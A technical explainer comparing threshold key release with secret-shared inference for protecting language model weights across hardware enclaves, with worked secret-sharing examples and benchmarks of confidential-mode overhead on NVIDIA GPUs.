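# Protecting model weights across several enclaves: threshold key release compared with secret-shared inference

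## Two places to split the trust

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. A developer may want to keep its weights secret while running the model on computers that other people control, such as a cloud provider's servers, a customer's data centre or independent operators' machines.

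Encryption protects model weights in storage, even on someone else's disk, but not while the model runs. Inference, the computation that turns an input into an answer, multiplies the input by the weights, and an ordinary processor needs the decrypted values to do that. For this reason, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists full decryption as a requirement. It describes homomorphic encryption, which computes on numbers while they stay encrypted, as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

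Owners usually protect model weights with hardware that keeps the decrypted weights away from the machine's operator. A flaw in the hardware vendor's chips can undo this protection. To avoid depending on one vendor, an owner can spread the trust over several by splitting either the key that decrypts the weights or the weights themselves.

### Enclaves and the weight key

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read. The processor blocks access even by the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), and it disables debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run. An enclave can hold a single program or a whole virtual computer. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide the second kind, called a confidential virtual machine. Large models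 run mostly on GPUs, so those chips need protection too, and Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode for this.

Isolation is of little use unless the owner can tell a real enclave from an imitation, which attestation makes possible. The processor computes hashes (short fingerprints) of the firmware, operating system and application code that the enclave started with, and signs them. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain that the signature can be trusted because the signing key is rooted in the hardware and the processor's manufacturer vouches for it. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values.

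Attestation then controls which enclave can decrypt the weights. The owner encrypts them with a symmetric key (the weight key), stores the encrypted file anywhere convenient, and gives the key to a key management service. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave opens a secure connection to that service and sends a signed attestation document containing a fresh public key. The service verifies the document, encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the untrusted host that relays the messages learns nothing from them. The enclave recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

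Much of the trust can end up with one company. In Bartock and colleagues' worked example, the model runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud, an Intel service verifies the attestation, and an Intel key broker applies the release policy before it requests the key from a separate key manager. The example illustrates the workflow, and the draft allows for other products, but in this setup a flaw at Intel would affect several steps at once.

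A vendor break is a flaw or attack that lets someone read secrets from one vendor's enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side channels (which infer secrets from traces such as cache behaviour), physical attacks on memory, components tampered with before delivery, and theft of the keys behind attestation, which lets an attacker forge the signed documents. They also point out that if the key sits in a cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching an enclave. Spreading the key over several holders is an obvious defence against this account takeover. Whether it also protects against a vendor break depends on what happens to the key afterwards.

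### Splitting a number

In a proper secret-sharing scheme, a set of shares below the threshold gives no information about the secret. Simply cutting the secret into pieces doesn't achieve this. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* gives the example of a 500-bit secret cut into five 100-bit parts. All five are needed to restore it, but each holder already knows a fifth of it. Giving each of five machines a fifth of a model's layers has the same defect.

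In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to do this for any threshold. His method splits a secret D into n pieces, any k of which restore it. The pieces are the values at 1, 2, 3, ..., n of a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is D. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than both D and n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Restoring the secret requires division, and a prime modulus makes it possible to divide by anything except zero.

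Take a 2-of-3 scheme with p = 17 and D = 11. With k = 2 the polynomial is a straight line, and suppose the random slope comes out as 5:

q(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

The three shares are q(1) = 16, q(2) = 21 − 17 = 4 and q(3) = 26 − 17 = 9. Suppose the first and third holders pool theirs. The slope is (9 − 16) / (3 − 1), or −7 / 2. Modulo 17, −7 equals 10, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5, and stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The first share alone establishes only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. Exactly one line through that point fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and all 17 are equally likely. For a real 32-byte weight key, the owner must use a much larger prime or split the key into blocks and share each one separately, but the procedure is the same.

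Shamir proposed threshold schemes with key storage in mind. A single copy of a key can be lost in one accident, and every extra copy is another thing to steal. A threshold scheme tolerates some loss and some theft at the same time. The owner can also issue new shares of the same secret from a fresh polynomial, so a thief who collects one share before the change and another after it cannot combine them. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key to sign a cheque, and later destroys the key.

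Additive sharing is simpler and suits computation better. The shares are random numbers that add up to the secret, usually modulo a power of two because computer arithmetic already wraps around that way. All the shares are needed to restore the secret. For example, with two parties and arithmetic modulo 2⁸ = 256, we can share 77 by drawing a random first share, say 200, and setting the second to 77 − 200 = −123, which is 133 modulo 256. Adding the shares gives 200 + 133 = 333, and 333 − 256 = 77. In the same way, we can share 50 as 90 and 216.

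Each party can now add its two shares without speaking to the other. The first gets 200 + 90 = 34 modulo 256, the second gets 133 + 216 = 93, and 34 + 93 = 127, which is indeed 77 + 50. Multiplying a shared value by a number that both parties know is local as well. Multiplying two shared values is not. Written out with x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, the product is

xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

The first party can compute x₁y₁ and the second x₂y₂, but each of the two middle terms combines numbers from both parties. Without those terms, the example yields 80 + 56 = 136 instead of the correct 77 × 50 = 3850, or 10 modulo 256. To compute the missing part without revealing their shares, the parties must exchange disguised values. Many protocols, including the one in PUMA, a system that runs a language model on secret-shared weights, are designed largely to make these exchanges efficient. Some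 give the parties matched random values in advance, called correlated randomness, to reduce how much they have to send while a user is waiting.

How safe this is depends on what the parties can do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees. This fairly describes an attacker who can read an enclave's memory but cannot change its program. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. In the addition above, a malicious second party could report 94 instead of 93, making the sum 128, and the first party could not detect the error. Protocols that withstand malicious parties add checks, such as authentication tags on the shares, which require extra computation and traffic. Each protocol also has a limit on how many parties may be corrupt at once, and its security guarantees do not hold beyond that limit.

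### One token at a time

The overhead of the exchanges depends on how a language model produces text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights, applies non-linear functions, and passes the result to the next layer. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass through the layers and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, each new token goes back through the model to produce the next, until a special token marks the end (*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems*, 2025). An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes one prefill pass and 499 decode passes. The passes cannot overlap, because each starts from the token the previous one produced.

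On ordinary hardware, memory speed limits decode. As *Nexus* (2025) explains, each pass does little arithmetic per request but must read the full weights and the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens. Operators reduce this problem by batching many users' requests, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Batching raises the machine's total output but somewhat slows the response to each user. According to *SiFAR* (2026), the time per output token makes up most of the total waiting time in many uses of language models, which makes any delay inside a decode pass a significant problem.

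Even delays between chips in one machine affect inference speed. *LIMINAL* (2025) varied the time that chips need to synchronize from 200 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds, and found that reducing it below 2.5 microseconds substantially increased tokens per second for each user. The effect grew with faster memory. With the HBM3 memory of recent GPUs, spreading the model over as many as 128 chips helped even when delays were long. A network delay of one millisecond, which is plausible between separate data centres, is a hundred times the longest delay in that range, which covers only tightly built systems.

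A joint computation on shares takes many rounds. A round is one exchange of messages on which the next step depends, and each round adds at least one network delay. All the multiplications within one matrix product can share a round, so the number of rounds depends on the model's depth and the kinds of function in it, and hardly on how many weights each matrix has. A long prompt slows inference less than a long answer because prefill goes through the layers only once, though it sends more data, while decode goes through them again for every token. Suppose, for illustration, that a pass takes 1,000 rounds at one millisecond each. The network then adds a second to every token and more than eight minutes to an answer of 500 tokens, excluding computing time, and faster processors would not reduce that delay.

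### The two designs

In threshold release, the owner splits the 32-byte weight key into Shamir shares and gives one to each of several key holders, which may run in enclaves from different vendors. When a serving enclave, usually a confidential virtual machine with GPUs attached, starts up, it sends its attestation to the holders. Each holder checks the attestation independently and, if it passes, sends its share encrypted to that enclave. With enough shares, the enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and answers requests as an ordinary server would. It doesn't need the holders again until it restarts. EigenAI works this way. The exchange of shares involves very little data and happens before the first request, so it adds nothing to the time per token. The serving enclave can destroy the key after use, like Shamir's cheque-signing machine, but it has to keep the whole model in plaintext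 for as long as it serves.

In secret-shared inference, the owner splits every weight into shares and gives each computing party one set. The parties can be enclaves from different vendors, or ordinary machines whose operators the owner trusts not to collude. The user's prompt is also split into shares. The parties work through the layers together, exchanging masked values whenever the computation multiplies two shared numbers or applies a non-linear function, and only the answer is put back together at the end. No party ever sees the full weights or intermediate values. Each party must store at least as much data as the original model, and often more. For example, a 16-bit weight that the protocol handles as a 64-bit number takes up four times the space in every share. Each token also requires its own series of communication rounds between the parties.

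The attacker's goal here is to obtain the full plaintext weights. (Both designs still allow someone to copy a model by training another on its answers.) Under threshold release, the attacker can collect the encrypted file and enough key shares to decrypt it, which becomes harder as the owner adds independent holders and raises the threshold. The attacker can also read the weights from the serving enclave's memory, and breaking one vendor's hardware may be enough to do so. An attacker with stolen attestation keys could also impersonate the enclave, and every holder that accepts the vendor's signature would send the impostor its share. Under secret-shared inference, no single enclave holds the plaintext weights, so the attacker needs shares from enough computing parties to restore them. If each party runs on a different vendor's hardware, breaking one vendor's hardware yields only numbers that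 are indistinguishable from random ones, provided that the protocol tolerates one corrupt party of the kind the attacker controls.

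## EigenAI: key shares released to an attested enclave

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes every step of a threshold key release, although the key in this system decrypts records, not model weights. EigenAI is a platform from Eigen Labs that lets outsiders check a language model's answers. It is meant for uses such as trading bots and settling prediction markets, where money depends on the answer and the parties may not trust whoever runs the model.

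An operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the answer together, and publishes the encrypted record with a signed receipt. For a fixed period afterwards, anyone can dispute the answer. EigenAI's software produces the same bytes whenever it runs the same request on the same type of GPU, so a committee of verifiers can settle a dispute by repeating the run and comparing the results. If at least two thirds of the committee get the operator's answer, it stands. Otherwise the operator loses money it deposited in advance. The verifiers must read the request to repeat it, and the request may be confidential, so EigenAI lets only attested enclaves decrypt it.

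### How the key reaches the enclave

Operators encrypt all records to one public key. EigenAI splits the matching private key with a scheme such as Shamir's and spreads the shares over a network of key holders, which the verifiers run alongside their enclaves. In a dispute, each verifier on the committee goes through these steps:

1. The verifier boots an enclave from the approved software image. The hardware produces a quote, as the signed attestation document is called.
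2. Each key holder checks that the quote comes from a genuine enclave, that the software is an approved version, and that the quote is fresh. Without the freshness check, an attacker could replay an old one.
3. The key holders open encrypted connections to the enclave. Both ends attest, so the enclave also knows that it is dealing with real key holders.
4. The holders send their shares, and the enclave rebuilds the private key in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.
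5. The enclave decrypts the record, runs the request again and compares the answers.
6. The enclave overwrites the private key and the other secrets from the session.

The scheme is t-of-n, and Alves and colleagues assume that fewer than t colluding holders learn nothing useful. They don't specify t, n, or a mix of hardware vendors for the holders, and they report no timings for the key release.

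They also assume that the enclaves are sound, and the threshold does not relax that assumption, because every committee member rebuilds the whole private key. A committee of twenty would put twenty complete copies in memory at about the same time, and one broken enclave would leak the key. The encrypted records are in a public data store, so an attacker who stole the key could read every record encrypted to it, including the undisputed ones. EigenAI limits the damage by changing the key periodically, and the holders refuse to release retired keys. This protects later records, but not those encrypted to a key the attacker already has.

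None of this protects the model weights. Operators and verifiers both need the weights to run the model, and Alves and colleagues describe no encryption for the weights. The key holders act only when someone disputes an answer.

### The same procedure for a weight key

EigenAI needs a public and a private key because many operators write records that they shouldn't all be able to read. A model's owner encrypts only one file, once, so a symmetric weight key is enough. The owner can generate this key itself without gaining any new access, because it already has the weights.

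Suppose the owner wants five holders and a threshold of three. It encrypts the weights, splits the 32-byte key into five shares, checks each holder's attestation and sends it one share. Along with the share goes a signed policy listing the software hashes that a serving enclave may have and whether its GPU must be in confidential mode. The owner then deletes its working copy of the key. When a server starts up, the release could run as follows:

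1. The serving enclave creates a fresh key pair for this start and asks each holder for a challenge, a random number that the holder will accept only once.
2. The enclave obtains a quote covering its software hashes, its fresh public key and all five challenges. The GPU supplies its own signed evidence.
3. Each holder independently looks for its own challenge in the quote, follows the signature back to the vendor, checks that the vendor has not revoked the certificates, and compares the hashes with the policy.
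4. Each satisfied holder encrypts its share with the enclave's fresh public key, so nobody who relays the messages can read it.
5. The enclave combines three shares into the weight key and decrypts the weights.
6. The enclave erases the weight key and starts answering requests.

A dishonest holder could send a false share. Shamir's method would then produce a wrong key without warning, so the owner should use a form of encryption that detects a wrong key. If the enclave detects one, it can collect the remaining shares and try other sets of three. With five holders, there are only ten such sets.

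An EigenAI verifier needs a decrypted record only for one repeat run, whereas an enclave serving a model may hold the decrypted weights for months. Erasing the weight key after decryption is still worthwhile because many side channels leak data slowly, and a 32-byte key is far easier to extract than many gigabytes of weights. A thief who gets the key can decrypt the weight file, which the owner may have stored in an unprotected place.

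### Release by a single authority

The products and reference designs for protecting weights use a simpler arrangement. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for confidential virtual machines, the model provider writes a release policy, and a single key-management authority gives the model key to any workload whose attestation matches it. NVIDIA keeps this role separate from the platform operator, whose staff should see neither keys nor decrypted weights. However, NVIDIA lists "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator" among the threats the design does not stop. Because the key-release authority controls the expected hashes as well as the keys, a corrupt administrator could add the hash of a program that exports the weights, and the system would release the key to that program.

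The Weight Custody Manifest partly addresses this. It is an open standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published as a developer preview in 2026. The manifest identifies a model and lists the software and hardware that may decrypt it. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, both the model's builder and its custodian sign this policy. The key broker, which the custodian operates, accepts only a manifest that it is configured to trust, so neither signatory can loosen the policy alone. But the custodian's broker has the complete key, and someone who takes over the broker can ignore the manifest.

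The evidence that the standard works on real hardware comes mostly from OPAQUE. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration runs in one ordinary process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 conformance tests check the protocol's logic but skip cryptographic verification of GPUs.

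Other systems give the single authority to a different party or service. Corvex (2026), a company that rents out AI hardware, announced a product in which the model builder verifies the machine before any key is released to it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where one service stores the policies, checks attestations and hands out decryption keys. That service runs in its own enclave, which should stop an administrator from reading the keys directly, but a vendor break affecting that enclave would still expose all the keys.

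The table compares these arrangements with a threshold of three out of five. It assumes that different people run the five holders.

| Failure | Single authority | Three of five holders |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controls one key server or its administrator | The attacker gets the weight key | The attacker gets one share, which reveals nothing |
| One key server goes offline | New enclaves cannot start without a backup server, which also needs the key | New enclaves start as usual |
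| A vendor break exposes the key servers' hardware | The attacker gets the weight key | The attacker gets that vendor's shares, which are useless if there are fewer than three |
| A vendor break exposes the serving enclave | The attacker gets the weights | The attacker gets the weights |
| An attacker steals attestation keys and impersonates a serving enclave | The authority sends the weight key | The holders send their shares |

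The threshold protects against one dishonest or broken key holder and against one compromised administrator. It doesn't help in the last two rows. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the authorized hardware or from an attacker who has extracted the hardware's key.

Even the advantages depend on how the owner distributes the holders across vendors' hardware. If one vendor's hardware is broken, the key stays secret only if that hardware holds fewer than t shares. If the owner also wants to switch off every holder on the broken hardware and keep running, the other vendors must hold at least t shares between them. Two vendors cannot meet both conditions, because each would need t shares to carry on without the other, and t shares are enough to leak the key. Three vendors can meet both, with one share each in a 2-of-3 scheme or two, two and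 one in a 3-of-5 scheme.

Policy changes are another weak point. If one person at the owner's company can send all five holders a new list of approved software, that person can get the key as easily as the corrupt administrator can in NVIDIA's design. The holders should therefore require several signatures on every change, as the Weight Custody Manifest does with its two signatories.

A single authority can be reasonable when the owner of the weights runs it, because the owner already has the weights and doesn't need to trust anyone new. The key server still adds some risk because it must stay online and answer outside requests, whereas the owner can keep its own copy of the weights offline. A threshold is more useful when someone else holds the key or when the owner wants protection against its own staff. A brief search found no deployed system that releases weight keys by quorum across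 several hardware vendors.

### Decrypting without handing over the shares

The serving enclave can also obtain the weight key through threshold decryption. Each holder applies its share of the private key to the encrypted message and sends only the result, not the share. Combining enough of these partial results decrypts the message without rebuilding the private key.

The method uses a mathematical group in which it is easy to raise an element g to a power x but infeasible to recover x from g^x. Each holder has a share of a long-term private key x, and the public key is g^x. The owner picks a random number r, encrypts the weight key using (g^x)^r, and stores R = g^r next to the encrypted key. Anyone who knows x can decrypt the weight key, because R^x equals (g^x)^r. The holders have to compute R^x from their shares of x.

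Take the earlier 2-of-3 example, with the secret 11, a first share of 16 and a third share of 9, all modulo 17. Restoring a Shamir secret amounts to multiplying each share by a known number and adding the results. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, and for the first and third they are 10 and 8:

10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232 = 11 (mod 17)

The same sum works in the exponent. The first holder sends R^16 and the third sends R^9. In a group with 17 elements, where exponents wrap around at 17, the recipient computes

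(R^16)^10 × (R^9)^8 = R^232 = R^11

This value unlocks the weight key. In such a small group, the recipient could find the shares by trying all 17 exponents, but real groups are far too large for that.

*Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (Haller, Leinweber and colleagues, 2026) presents SpliTEE, a software library that uses enclaves to speed up threshold decryption. Threshold decryption is slow mainly because the recipient must check every partial result. In the standard scheme, each holder attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result is correct without revealing the holder's key share. In SpliTEE's split-key variant, the holder's enclave computes the partial result and signs it, so the recipient only has to check the signature. That check takes two elliptic-curve multiplications instead of eight, and these multiplications take up the most computing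 time in these schemes.

Haller and colleagues timed the whole operation on a cluster of 20 Intel servers. With three parties, one of which could be faulty, the split-key variant ran 1.2 times as fast as the standard scheme, and with 129 parties, 64 of which could be faulty, it ran 2.5 times as fast. All the enclaves used Intel SGX, which isolates single programs, so the experiment doesn't cover a mix of vendors.

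An attacker who breaks one holder's enclave gets that holder's share and can sign false partial results, but the private key stays secret. The final decryption reveals that something is wrong, and the honest parties can find the false result by trying different combinations. This is quick for five holders, but for 129 the worst case is more than 10³⁷ combinations, so large groups have to rely on the enclaves to make such failures rare.

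SpliTEE also has a common-key variant, in which every enclave holds the entire private key and uses it only after enough parties have signed their approval. This variant ran 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as the standard scheme. Breaking any one enclave leaks the key, so adding vendors would give an attacker more targets. Its speed is also little advantage here, since the split-key variant was slightly faster in groups that tolerate 16 or more faulty parties.

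An owner could use the split-key variant to protect weights, but each key-share holder would have to check the serving enclave's attestation and encrypt its partial result to that enclave. SpliTEE's parties broadcast their partial results to each other. With a weight key, anyone who collected enough of these results could unlock it.

The long-term private key would then be safe from a broken serving enclave. This helps when one group of holders guards many models. The owner can encrypt each model's weight key with the same public key, and a broken enclave exposes only the weight key of the model it serves. If the holders released their shares of the private key instead, the attacker could decrypt every model's weight key. With the same change in EigenAI, a broken verifier would expose only the disputed records it had decrypted, instead of everything under the current key. An owner can also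 keep its models separate by splitting each weight key separately, as in the procedure above, but it must then distribute new shares for every model.

Joint decryption changes very little for the model being served. It produces the plaintext weight key inside the serving enclave, and the decrypted weights end up in memory, including GPU memory, as they do when the enclave rebuilds the key from shares. SpliTEE's holders cooperate on one small decryption and take no part in running the model.

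### What the exchange costs

Schambach and colleagues timed attestation on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. It took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, from the start of the process until the machine received the verdict. A real release would take somewhat longer. The verifier ran on the same host and had Intel's certificates in a local cache, so there was no network delay, and the researchers skipped part of the signature check because their machine was a pre-production model.

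Adding holders need not lengthen the wait, because the enclave can put all their challenges into one quote, which the holders check in parallel. If each of five holders required its own quote and the enclave produced them one after another, the total would be closer to six seconds. Either delay would be tolerable for a server that starts once and then runs for weeks. The speed-ups from SpliTEE matter even less here, because SpliTEE is designed for systems that perform threshold operations constantly, such as replicated databases and blockchains.

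Releasing the key shares requires little data. As a rough estimate, a quote with its certificates takes up a few kilobytes, the GPU's evidence adds a similar amount, and an encrypted share adds about a hundred bytes. The total is several kilobytes per holder, or a few tens of kilobytes for five holders. The language model that Schambach and colleagues used in their speed tests has 8 billion parameters at one byte each, or about 8 gigabytes. Downloading it over a 10-gigabit connection takes more than six seconds, while 50 kilobytes take 40 microseconds plus the network delay.

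The enclave doesn't repeat this exchange for each token. Schambach and colleagues compared a model behind their attestation system with the same model in an ordinary confidential virtual machine and found no measurable difference in speed. This comparison doesn't measure any slowdown from confidential mode itself. An owner may want the enclave to renew its authorization periodically. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, an enclave that doesn't renew on schedule must stop serving and wipe its key. With hourly renewal, the server would repeat the exchange 24 times a day, however many tokens it generated.

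## Confidential serving on NVIDIA Blackwell: plaintext weights and low overhead

Releasing the weight key takes seconds, but the decrypted weights may then stay in memory for months. The serving enclave that holds them spans an Intel or AMD processor, which runs the confidential virtual machine, and one or more NVIDIA GPUs, which run the model. The weights have to travel to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its expansion cards, and the server's operator can tap that link.

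### From the disk to the GPU

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA protects the link on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and its later Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the same design from outside, by monitoring an H100's drivers. The table shows the weights at each step of the route.

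| Place | State of the weights | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Disk or network | Encrypted | The weight key |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Plaintext to programs inside it, encrypted in the memory chips | A key that the processor keeps for this virtual machine |
| Bounce buffer in ordinary host memory | Encrypted | A session key that only the virtual machine and the GPU have |
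| PCIe link | Encrypted | The same session key |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Firewalls in the GPU that block outside access |

The host passes the encrypted file to the virtual machine, which decrypts it with the weight key. Programs inside the virtual machine can then read the plaintext, but the memory chips hold only ciphertext because the processor encrypts whatever it writes to them.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so NVIDIA's driver encrypts the weights a second time and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read. The driver encrypts them with AES-GCM, using a session key that it and the GPU agree on when the GPU starts up. AES-GCM attaches a tag to each message so that the recipient can detect any change. Both sides also count the messages, so an old one sent again fails the check. The GPU fetches the ciphertext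 over PCIe, decrypts it and writes the plaintext weights to a protected region of its own memory. The virtual machine can then erase its copy.

Some newer systems can avoid the bounce buffer. TDISP, a standard for attaching devices directly to an enclave, lets the GPU exchange data with the virtual machine's memory while the link hardware encrypts it. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect TDISP to be faster, but both the processor and the GPU must support it. The weights are still plaintext in GPU memory.

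Outsiders can check only part of this design. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the metadata readable. Serving software normally copies weights to the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but the researchers could not determine whether that route is equally well protected because much of CUDA is closed source.

### Plaintext in GPU memory

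Serving software copies the weights into GPU memory once, at startup, and afterwards only reads them. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that GPU memory therefore holds an unchanging copy of the whole model for as long as the service runs. Confidential mode controls who may read that memory but does not encrypt it. According to the paper, encryption would add too much overhead because the GPU has to read the weights at high speed on every pass.

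The access control blocks much of what the host could otherwise read. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host, 7.94% of the reads returned a value in ordinary mode and 0.02% did in confidential mode. The host also loses access to the protected region of GPU memory in confidential mode. About a thousand register fields remained readable, and the researchers have asked NVIDIA to explain what they do.

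Published accounts disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its GPU memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100, which is closely related to the B200, encrypts its memory, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not audit any security properties. Jain and colleagues say that neither Hopper nor Blackwell encrypts GPU memory, but they ran their experiments on L40S cards, which belong to neither generation, so they did not measure this either.

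NVIDIA's documentation fits their account better. In the release notes for its Trusted Computing Solutions, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, encrypts the traffic to those chips. The entry for the B200, whose memory sits in the same package as the processor, contains no such statement, though this omission is weak evidence. Even if the B200 did encrypt its memory, it would have to decrypt the weights for every program with permission to read them, so encryption would help against someone who probes the memory chips but not against someone who takes over the serving software.

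Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make a stolen copy of GPU memory hard to use. Serving software normally places weights in long, orderly runs, so it is easy to recognize where each layer begins. CloakLM scatters the weights across physical memory and periodically moves them again. In two of the test models, the share of memory ranges backed by adjacent physical pages fell from over 90% to below 3%. A reshuffle took about 1.6 to 3 seconds, and the researchers measured no slowdown between reshuffles.

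This makes the weights harder to steal but does not make them secret. The GPU needs a record of where the weights are, and an attacker who can read that record, or change the programs running on the GPU, can undo the scattering. Jain and colleagues exclude such attackers and assume that the host's operating system is trustworthy, an assumption that enclaves are meant to make unnecessary. An owner could still use CloakLM inside an enclave as a second layer of protection against physical attacks.

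### What NVIDIA does not promise

Besides a compromised key-release administrator, NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks and vulnerable inference code inside the enclave. Serving software is large and handles requests from strangers, and a bug in it could expose the weights even if all the hardware worked as intended. Attestation would not catch such a bug, because the vulnerable program is the one the owner approved.

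Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper is more specific about physical attacks. It covers devices inserted into the PCIe link or between the processor and its memory chips, and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues count opening the chip package to probe the GPU's memory among the excluded attacks, and describe it as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A data centre that hosts a very valuable model may still face an attacker who can afford to destroy several chips.

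NVIDIA has closed some side channels. The GPU disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing. A development mode leaves them on, but a GPU in that mode fails the attestation that the key holders check.

The serving enclave depends on both chips. The weights pass through the confidential virtual machine as plaintext on their way to the GPU, and the virtual machine controls the GPU afterwards. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. Researchers have extracted secrets from current enclaves, and Gu and colleagues cite a series of published flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Vendors fix many such flaws with firmware updates, but an update cannot recover weights already copied.

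### Measuring the cost on a B200

Confidential mode has little effect on arithmetic inside a GPU, but it slows communication between the processor and the GPU and among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured these effects on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. They ran each workload twice on the same GPUs with identical disks, once with confidential mode and TDX on and once with both off.

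This pairing removes many of the differences that usually distort such comparisons. The researchers also rebooted before each run, because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a slow state. One early run without a reboot showed a 16% performance loss on a workload that actually lost 2%. They always switched TDX and the GPU's confidential mode together, so the results show the combined overhead but not how much each adds.

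The main test model was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that has 229 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token. The table gives the loss in tokens per second for several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Loss in throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Within noise in the main test |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% |
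| Eight GPUs, same model and answer length | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| One GPU, 8-billion-parameter model, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |

Asad and Grunseid summarize the overhead as 1 to 3% for a well-configured system and 30 to 40% for a standard installation. The lower range applies to long answers and patched software. Their figures for four and eight GPUs are medians of five runs, but most of their other multi-GPU results come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points.

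Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. NVIDIA, which has a similar interest, also reports minimal overhead for a Qwen 3.5 model on Blackwell. The benchmark is more credible than a bare marketing claim because it uses a paired design and reports losses of 30% or more, but it covers only one server. It also excludes the time taken by confidential virtual machine startup and attestation, which Schambach and colleagues measured on other hardware.

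### Sending work to the GPU

A GPU runs a model as a sequence of small programs called kernels, each of which performs a step such as multiplying two matrices. The CPU normally submits each kernel separately, and in confidential mode each submission has to pass through an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. With all eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, a submission took about 31 microseconds.

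The small increase adds up because it recurs for every kernel and every token. The researchers measured this with a test program that imitates one decode pass of a 36-layer model, with about 181 submissions. Confidential mode lengthened the pass from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, a factor of 2.41. That is roughly 20 extra microseconds per submission, so their simple rule of 12 microseconds underestimates the added time in this case.

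A CUDA graph removes most of the delay. The software records the whole sequence of kernels once, and the CPU can then start it with a single submission. The GPU does the same work, but the encrypted command channel no longer delays every step. With the entire pass in one graph, confidential mode increased the time by about 4%, from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

Real serving software doesn't always achieve this. vLLM, a widely used serving program, splits its graph at every attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight simultaneous requests, it still made about 185 submissions per pass. Throughput fell 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Larger batches would reduce the percentage loss, since each pass would take longer while the delay per pass stayed about the same.

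Copying new tokens back to the processor after each pass causes a related delay. In ordinary mode, serving software can copy them while the GPU begins the next pass. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and holds up the program that schedules the work, so the GPU waits. This caused the 34 to 39% losses in the table, which Asad and Grunseid measured with SGLang, another serving program. At 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%.

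Moving the copying to a separate worker thread lets the scheduler continue. Together with other patches, this reduced the loss to between −0.2% and 0.6% in the main single-GPU test. A wider set of prompt and answer lengths gave a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%. These tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, whose longer passes make any fixed delay less noticeable than in the 8-billion-parameter model that lost 39%. But in another single-GPU test, the worker cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without confidential mode. An owner should check whether its serving software includes such a worker before relying on the 1 to 3% figure.

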